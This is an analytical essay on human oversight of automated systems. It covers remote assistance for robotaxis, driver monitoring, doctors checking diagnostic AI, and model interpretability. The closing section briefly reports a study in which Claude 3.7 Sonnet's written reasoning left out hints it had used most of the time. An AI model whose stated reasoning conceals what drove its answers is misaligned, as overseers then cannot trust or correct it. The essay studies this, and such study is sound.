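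Tesla is the main exception to the rule that remote staff only advise. As a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car that is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stranded car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but the company wrote to the senator that nobody had used it outside training. California has passed a law requiring remote drivers, but not remote advisers, to be based in the US and hold a US licence. It takes effect in July 2028, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

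In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once, so each agent has fewer moving cars to support. The fleet drives four million miles each week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If the cars average 20 mph, that is about 17 moving cars per agent. An agent can support this many only because most cars need no help most of the time. By October the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars.

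A shared pool of remote staff works badly if many cars need help at once. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze at dark traffic lights and blocked other traffic. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) adds that the cars were waiting for confirmation from remote staff. If 700 cars sent a request together and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need five minutes to answer them all.

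It is hard to judge from outside how much driverless cars depend on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo said that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Frequent requests could mean that the software is weak or only that it is cautious, so it would be more useful to know how often an agent's answer changes what the car does. The companies have not published that figure either.

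### The wrong answer in Austin

A remote worker wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that it was not facing a school bus with active signals, although the situation was slow and the conditions were favourable. It was daylight, the road was dry, and the Waymo, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. According to the NTSB, three cars passed the bus before the software sent its query, and a fourth passed before the worker replied.

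The agent had both time and authority, because the car was stationary until the agent's answer set it moving. Either the agent's information or their judgement failed, and the NTSB has not yet determined which. The senator's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw a delayed picture. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines on local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical signal delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, too short to matter much beside a parked bus.

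Waymo and the other companies say that their software can reject bad advice. That protection works when the software can detect the danger itself, so it is weakest when the software most needs a person's help. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, however, the software had requested help because it could not confidently identify what its sensors detected, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

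Remote assistance is also in tension with Liu and Xu's condition that human decisions must take effect. The remote worker has less control if the car can reject a suggestion, but if it can't, one mistaken click could send the car into traffic. Companies have sensibly chosen to let the software reject suggestions, but "human oversight" then overstates the remote worker's role. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce their own errors, and in Austin the car had stopped correctly until a person told it otherwise. The software may still handle school buses poorly on its own. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether a 2025 software fix worked.

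### Watching the driver, or removing the driver

One response to the Tempe crash is to have cars monitor their drivers and warn them when they look away. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. It also put a second person back in the vehicle. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem.

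The delay before an alert can determine whether a car stops in time. The Tempe operator looked down six seconds before impact. If an alert had sounded three seconds after she looked down and she had taken 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, the SUV would have stopped with about 25 feet to spare. If the alert had sounded after four seconds, it would have hit the woman at about 32 mph. A shorter delay would catch more lapses, but it would also interrupt drivers checking a mirror or speedometer, and drivers who get too many pointless warnings may learn to ignore them.

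A camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver has understood what is there. Monitoring therefore helps most by motivating drivers to watch the road. It does little for their skill, and it doesn't give them more time to react if a hazard appears a second before impact. It is still well worth having in Level 2 cars, because many of the known failures involved hazards that were visible long enough for a driver to react.

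The more radical reply is to remove the supervisor. This leaves nobody on board to become complacent, and the company has to build a car that can handle its own mistakes. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This strongly supports replacing ordinary drivers, but it doesn't show whether a good supervisor would have prevented some of the remaining crashes, because the comparison is with human drivers rather than supervised cars.

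A collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, shows what removing the driver means in an emergency. Waymo told NHTSA that a nine-year-old ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and was hit by a Waymo with nobody aboard. The car had been going 17 mph and had started to brake. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A remote agent in Michigan began work only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the car to the side of the road. The crash happened near an elementary school during drop-off, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts it in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The location raises the question of whether 17 mph was slow enough,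 and engineers have to settle that before the car sets off.

Companies that plan to remove the supervisor still face the supervision problem during development. Before a company can trust its software alone, it has to find out how often the software fails on real roads, and the usual way is to put a person behind the wheel. That person faces Bainbridge's problem at its worst, because the software drives well enough to be dull to watch but still needs supervision to be safe. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it used two operators, the camera system and a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. At that speed a car travels 110 feet during a three-second lapse, compared with 198 feet at 45 mph. A test programme can drive slowly to give its operators more time to react, but people who commute on a freeway in a Level 2 car cannot.

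## Whether a doctor's check makes an AI diagnosis safer

Doctors who use diagnostic AI usually have time to check its advice, which a driver lacks in an emergency, and they tend to have the training and authority that oversight requires. The usual safeguard is therefore for the program to advise and the doctor to decide. People who rely on this safeguard assume that a doctor and a program do better together than either does alone, because the doctor catches the program's errors.

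For a doctor's check to make an AI diagnosis safer, the doctor has to be right in some of the cases where the program is wrong, recognise those cases, and leave the program's correct answers alone. The doctor's own skill also has to last through months or years of working with the program. Researchers have tested each of these conditions on clinicians.

### When a check removes errors and when it adds them

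Suppose a program gets 5% of diagnoses wrong. Among 1,000 patients it makes 50 errors and is right 950 times. A doctor reviews every case, corrects some of the errors and replaces some of the right answers with wrong ones.

| Share of errors corrected | Share of right answers overturned | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 44 |
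| 50% | 4% | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 59 |

The check helps only if the doctor corrects more errors than they add. If e is the program's error rate, c the share of errors the doctor corrects and o the share of right answers the doctor overturns, the check helps when c × e is greater than o × (1 − e). With an error rate of 5%, a doctor who corrects half the errors can overturn at most 2.6% of the right answers before the check does net harm. With an error rate of 25%, the limit is about 17%. So a check that was useful with a poor program can become harmful with a good one, even if the doctor is as careful as before.

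This sum counts every error equally, which is a simplification. A doctor who corrects 25 missed cancers and sends 38 healthy people for an unnecessary scan has added errors overall, but most patients would probably accept the trade.

A doctor's check can add more errors than it removes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 written questions each. After each answer, they saw the answer of a language-model assistant called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could change their own. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases, about a third, but wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, about 10%. To match CORA's error count, they would have had to keep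 that second rate just under 5%. They finished with 128 errors, compared with CORA's 92.

The physicians were still more accurate with CORA's help, improving from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing its answers, they corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers. They had been right at first in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, so they knew enough to catch about half its errors. But they switched to a wrong answer in 17 of those 48, nearly always when they judged that the passages supported CORA's answer. The questions came from exams rather than clinics. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so it's unclear how much of the change came from CORA and how much from a second look.

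### Whether doctors can tell when the program is wrong

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

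When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In a bird identification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, doctors would be least able to check a program that is better than they are.

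Results varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers rather than doctors. The period covered also ended before most trials of language models. But experiments on clinicians show the same difficulty.

In 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found that good AI advice on skin images made clinicians more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, which supports the assumption that a doctor's check makes AI diagnosis safer. But faulty advice misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 study of this effect in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct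 ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

These radiologists showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop checking, because a machine produced it. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to hospitals, because the experiment used no real AI product, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and a program that was wrong in 30% of cases would be unlikely to stay in use. The experiment is much better evidence that experience reduces the effect without removing it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, found a similar pattern. Wrong risk estimates from a language model cut the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%, and the effect was largest among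 trainees early in their residency.

A program can also mislead a doctor by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. The result is still troubling, because an unmarked image gives the reader no particular reason to look again.

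More time might not solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to the AI's side, and they were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Their estimates were less accurate under time pressure, but they abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without it. In another experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work.

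Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm, but the course didn't eliminate it.

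Doctors can also make the opposite mistake to automation bias, giving a good program too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI may therefore only replace one mistake with the other, so that they correct more of its errors but also overturn more of its right answers.

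Some of this deference is not specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally whichever label it had.

### Trials of doctors using language models

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through up to six difficult cases, either with their usual reference sources or with GPT-4 as well (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the whole chain of reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, given a carefully written prompt, scored 92%.

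The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had a tool that diagnosed better than they did, but it barely improved their diagnoses. Goh and colleagues nevertheless warn against using the result to justify unsupervised AI, because clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts in each case. With a real patient, the doctor has to find out which facts matter, and that is a large part of the work.

Later trials found more benefit. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians but changed how they worked with the AI. Clinicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and commented on the disagreements. Those who consulted the AI first averaged 85%, and those who wrote down their own answers first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional sources.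 The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, which was not significantly different from the two groups with AI help.

The comparison with Goh's trial suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how doctors used the model, though the participants were different. Neither trial showed that doctors improved the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis was following the clinician's diagnosis, despite instructions not to. A doctor or an AI that copies the other's diagnosis can't catch the other's errors.

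Results were similar for treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 physicians in which those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on questions about how to manage a patient. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that they also took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. All these trials used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. By the arithmetic above, a stronger model leaves doctors fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change, unless doctors have become better at judging its answers.

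Real clinics are a harder test than written cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025, with 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) and 9,691 patients. The clinician decided and the AI checked, which reversed their usual roles. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, the software read the clinician's notes and showed a green, yellow or red light. A red light meant something needed review.

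Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients in the control group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians disregarded 23% of the alerts and followed 57% only in part, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The AI had found real problems, so the weak point was again clinicians' decisions about whether to believe it.

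### Where AI and radiologists do well together

The best evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares that standard with a system in which AI scored each examination's risk. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

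In a mammography trial, AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI support also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group. News reports called this a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty range ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result supports the claim the trial was designed to test, that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).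 Nobody yet knows how AI-supported screening affects deaths.

Results from routine use are also good. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share for more tests. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell. Neither study randomised women, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises particular caution about before-and-after comparisons like Denmark's.

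MASAI is good evidence for AI in breast screening, but it had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologist added. It tested removing a human check. About nine in ten examinations were read by one radiologist instead of two, with no sign that this harmed patients.

Sánchez offers a plausible reason why mammography goes better than open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

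The screening programmes also used AI to decide where human attention should go. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that the German software gave no prediction when its confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposes going further by having AI read the cases where its confidence is high and doctors handle the rest.

The earlier arithmetic shows why such a division could help. Suppose the program with 50 errors in 1,000 cases marks 200 cases as uncertain, and 30 of the errors are among them. A doctor who corrects half the errors but overturns 3% of right answers would leave about 54 errors after checking every case, and about 40 after checking only the 200 uncertain ones. However, nobody would check the 20 errors the program made with confidence, and the benefit disappears if its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

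### Whether doctors keep the skill to check

A doctor who rarely works without AI may become worse at noticing its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI that highlighted suspected growths raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this gain.

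In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Sánchez, who reviews the study, points out that it wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

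Even if the AI caused the whole fall, it might still be worth using. If a clinic gained 14 percentage points in detection whenever it used AI and lost 6 whenever it didn't, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 30% of examinations. Patients in the remaining examinations would be worse off, though, and so would everyone if the system failed. The larger worry for oversight is that doctors who rely on the program's marks may become less able to find what it misses. The Polish study didn't measure that, but its result fits Bainbridge's prediction that automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it.

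### Errors that no single doctor can see

Even a skilled and independent doctor would miss some failures, because they show only across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could notice the false alarms, but they had no alert to check when the program missed a case.

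A program's performance can also drift after a hospital installs it. In a British study of Google's mammography AI, the software caught more cancers than the first human reader on past images, with a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the incoming data had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time would have had little chance of noticing this. Noticing and fixing it takes someone who tracks results over thousands of patients and can change the threshold or switch the program off.

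## Whether people can understand how the machine decides

A hospital can find out that a program is failing by tracking its results over thousands of patients. To repair the program, or to guess where it will fail next, somebody also has to know why it gives the answers it does. Opacity means that people cannot tell why a program gives its answers. It has several causes, some much easier to remove than others.

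In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people may not understand how an algorithm decides. Two of them are secrecy and lack of expertise. A company may keep its product's workings secret, but regulators and large customers can end that by insisting on access. Most doctors could not read a diagnostic program's code even if they had it, but a hospital can hire someone who can.

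The remaining cause, the scale of a learned model, is harder to deal with because it persists even when an expert has full access to the model. *The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) explains that training usually starts with random internal numbers, then works backwards through the network's layers, adjusting each number to improve the overall result. Engineers don't choose the final values, and no single value means anything on its own. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million of them. Reading one per second without stopping would take nearly ten months and teach the reader nothing useful about skin cancer. The name "black box" is therefore slightly misleading, because anyone with the computer can see inside, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* points out, but they can't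 understand what they see.

"Understanding" a system can mean explaining one decision, knowing how the whole system works, or being able to predict what it will do. People can have one kind of understanding without another. Investigators could explain the Tempe SUV's behaviour almost to the tenth of a second, but nobody at Uber had predicted it. A good trial can let people predict how a retinal classifier will perform even if they can't explain its decisions, but only for patients, cameras and staff like those in the trial. Knowing how the system works matters most outside those conditions, or when the trial measured the wrong thing.

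### The asthma patients

In the 1990s American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, which produced readable rules from the same records, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

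Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the rule accurately described the records. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

A model can learn a correct pattern and still lead to dangerous decisions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 11 in 100 ordinary pneumonia patients die, while patients with asthma die at a rate of 5 in 100 with intensive care and 20 in 100 without it. A model trained on records of patients who received the usual care correctly learns the 5 in 100 rate and ranks asthma patients as safer than ordinary patients. If a hospital acts on the ranking and sends them home without intensive care, 20 in 100 die. The model predicted what happens to patients who get the usual care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen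 to them without it. Death under past treatment was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people cared about, the need for treatment.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because developers usually test a model on records held back from the same data, and the asthma patients in those records had also survived in intensive care.

Caruana's team returned to the problem with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates a patient's probability of dying, p, by adding up separate contributions:

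log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f(age) + g(asthma) + … + h(two factors combined) + …

The term b is a baseline, and each of the other terms is a curve or small table that training fits to the data. A doctor can plot the age curve and read off how much being 80 adds to the risk. The asthma term was visibly negative, and so was the term for a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also get quick treatment. A doctor who spots such a term can set it to zero or raise it without changing the rest of the model.

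The readable model was no less accurate than a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, was about 0.858, compared with 0.846 for the random forest.

The neural network had learned from the same records, so it probably contained the asthma pattern too. The researchers did not use it on patients, mainly because they worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. A tester can uncover some of these patterns by changing one fact in a patient's record, such as whether the patient has asthma, and seeing how the score changes. With 46 facts per patient, that takes 46 comparisons, but checking every pair takes 1,035 and every set of three takes 15,180. A readable model makes the patterns easier to inspect, but with either kind of model,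 someone with medical knowledge still has to notice which ones are absurd.

### An X-ray program that recognised the hospital

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those sources but 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University.

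The likely reason is that the network was partly identifying the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861. The researchers also trained a network to tell the sources apart, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. One of its cues was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

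Testing the program at a hospital that had supplied no training data exposed this flaw without anyone having to understand the network. The same test might well have missed the problem with the asthma rule, because other hospitals also give pneumonia patients with asthma extra care. Testing at other hospitals catches errors that come from the quirks of one hospital's data, but it is much less effective against a mistake that all the available data share. Being able to read the model helps a great deal with that kind of mistake.

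### What investigators can reconstruct after a crash

Investigators could trace the Tempe SUV's mistakes because its software consisted of separate modules, each of which passed its results to the next in a form that engineers had chosen. The log therefore listed objects, a predicted path for each and a decision about braking. The NTSB used it to identify the specific rule that discarded the woman's earlier movements whenever her classification changed, and engineers can rewrite such a rule. The log also showed that the software had classified her as a vehicle, but not why, because a trained classifier produces the label.

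A network trained end to end may keep no such list, so investigators would have only the camera footage that went in and the path that came out. They could see that the car failed to slow down, but not whether it had failed to detect the pedestrian, wrongly predicted her path or given too little weight to hitting her. Each fault needs a different repair, and which one occurred may affect whether anyone deserves blame, since people are seldom blamed for what they could not have known.

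The investigators could run the crash again, which they can't do with a human driver. They could feed the network the same footage with the pedestrian erased, moved a metre to the left or dressed in brighter clothes. If the planned path is the same with and without her, the network was ignoring her. These tests can establish what the car responds to without explaining how. They take a lot of computing, though, and investigators have to think of the right change to make.

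End-to-end driving has its own version of the asthma problem. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. Such a network matches the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. In a modular car, engineers would be unlikely to give the planner the dashboard light as an input.

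Some driving systems are partly open to inspection. In 2023 researchers in China published UniAD, which is trained as a whole but still produces tracked objects and predicted paths on the way to its driving plan. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write out a reason alongside the path they plan. Investigators can read these outputs. But a car could list a cyclist correctly and plan as though the cyclist were not there, so investigators would still have to test whether the plan depended on the list.

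### Whether medicine can use what it cannot explain

Some people conclude that an opaque system is unacceptable for serious decisions. One argument is about safety. If nobody knows how a program reaches its answers, nobody can find another rule like the asthma one before it kills someone. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks outsiders are right to be alarmed that AI's makers do not understand how their creations work. The other argument is about respect. A doctor owes a patient reasons for a treatment, but a doctor who acts on an opaque program's output cannot provide those reasons, because the program gives none that anyone can assess.

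The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled explanation. In London's view, good evidence that a treatment works justifies using it. He argues that developers should have to show that a program is reliable for a particular use, and that clinics should keep to that use. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* draws a similar comparison with steam engines, which people ran long before they understood the underlying mechanics.

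In medicine, too, convincing explanations have misled doctors. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often come before sudden death. In a later large trial of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. London is right that being able to explain a treatment is no substitute for testing it in a trial.

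London's comparison with lithium has a weakness. The case for lithium rests on trials that measured what happened to patients, but most diagnostic programs have only passed tests of whether their answers match the right labels, and the asthma model would have passed such a test. His argument therefore covers a program with evidence like that from the Swedish breast-screening trial, but not one with only a high accuracy score. A drug is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a program's inputs change with the scanner and with how staff fill in the records, so evidence about the program goes out of date sooner.

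Sparrow and Hatherley accept London's point if only medical outcomes matter. But they reply that patients also want to make their own choices, or at least share them with a doctor, and that an opaque program's recommendations can contain hidden value judgements. They add that when a program affects who gets treatment, people who are denied it are owed reasons that they could in principle accept or at least recognise as relevant.

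This reply is strong for treatment and rationing but weaker for diagnosis. A patient who asks why she needs to see an eye specialist can be told that a test that catches about 87 in 100 cases came back positive, and that she could lose her sight if she waits. That gives her a good reason to rely on the program without explaining how it works, and most patients are told about as much about a blood test. But a patient who learns that a program has ranked her low on a transplant list needs to know what it counted against her. Even in such cases, Sparrow and Hatherley conclude only that we have reason to prefer systems whose reasons we can follow, which is much weaker than calling for a ban on the others.

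Doctors are not fully transparent either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. A doctor's stated reasons may be just as unreliable. But a patient can question a doctor, ask for a second opinion and complain, and these options are useful even if the doctor's stated reasons are wrong.

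### Explanations that mislead

When a model's decisions are hard to understand, developers often add a second program to explain them. For images, this program usually produces a heat map that colours the regions that most affected the score. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

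Some heat maps depend little on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Several kinds of heat map changed as they should, but a few hardly did. Those maps were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the picture, so a doctor would have seen a sensible outline around a tumour whatever the network had learned. Heat maps also show where in an image the network responded, but not why. A bright patch over the left lung could be there for a good reason or because of a smudge on the image.

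Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a program is biased. In their 2023 trial, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they received advice from a deliberately biased program, for instance one that favoured pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. When the advice came with heat maps showing that the program was responding to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

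Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The pneumonia model supports this well because its data came as a table of 46 meaningful facts, and for data of that kind readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Images are harder because a single pixel of a mammogram means nothing by itself, so a sum of contributions from each pixel would be as hard to understand as the network. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with typical examples. These are easier to follow, but a user still has to trust the network's measure of which parts are alike.

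Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that people will use it better. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 online participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's full workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who saw only its answers, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants weren't property experts and had little at stake. Still, a readable model probably helps the people who check it before release, who have time to go through each curve, more than it helps a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

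### Language models and their written reasoning

Nobody can read a large language model the way Caruana's team read theirs. Researchers had some early success mapping combinations of neurons to concepts, but according to Astral Codex Ten, by 2025 different teams were producing different maps of the same model. A combination that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to unrelated text. Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team has made a similar move towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

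Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more hopeful, estimating that about 90% of the neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides) in one mid-sized model have a single main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but warns against treating the 90% as a jump from an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two figures measure different things. Even a correct list of every neuron's function would not explain how the neurons combine to produce a diagnosis.

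Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, in ordinary prose that a doctor can follow, but that prose may leave out what produced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A patient's values may also appear in a model's reasoning but have little effect on its answer.

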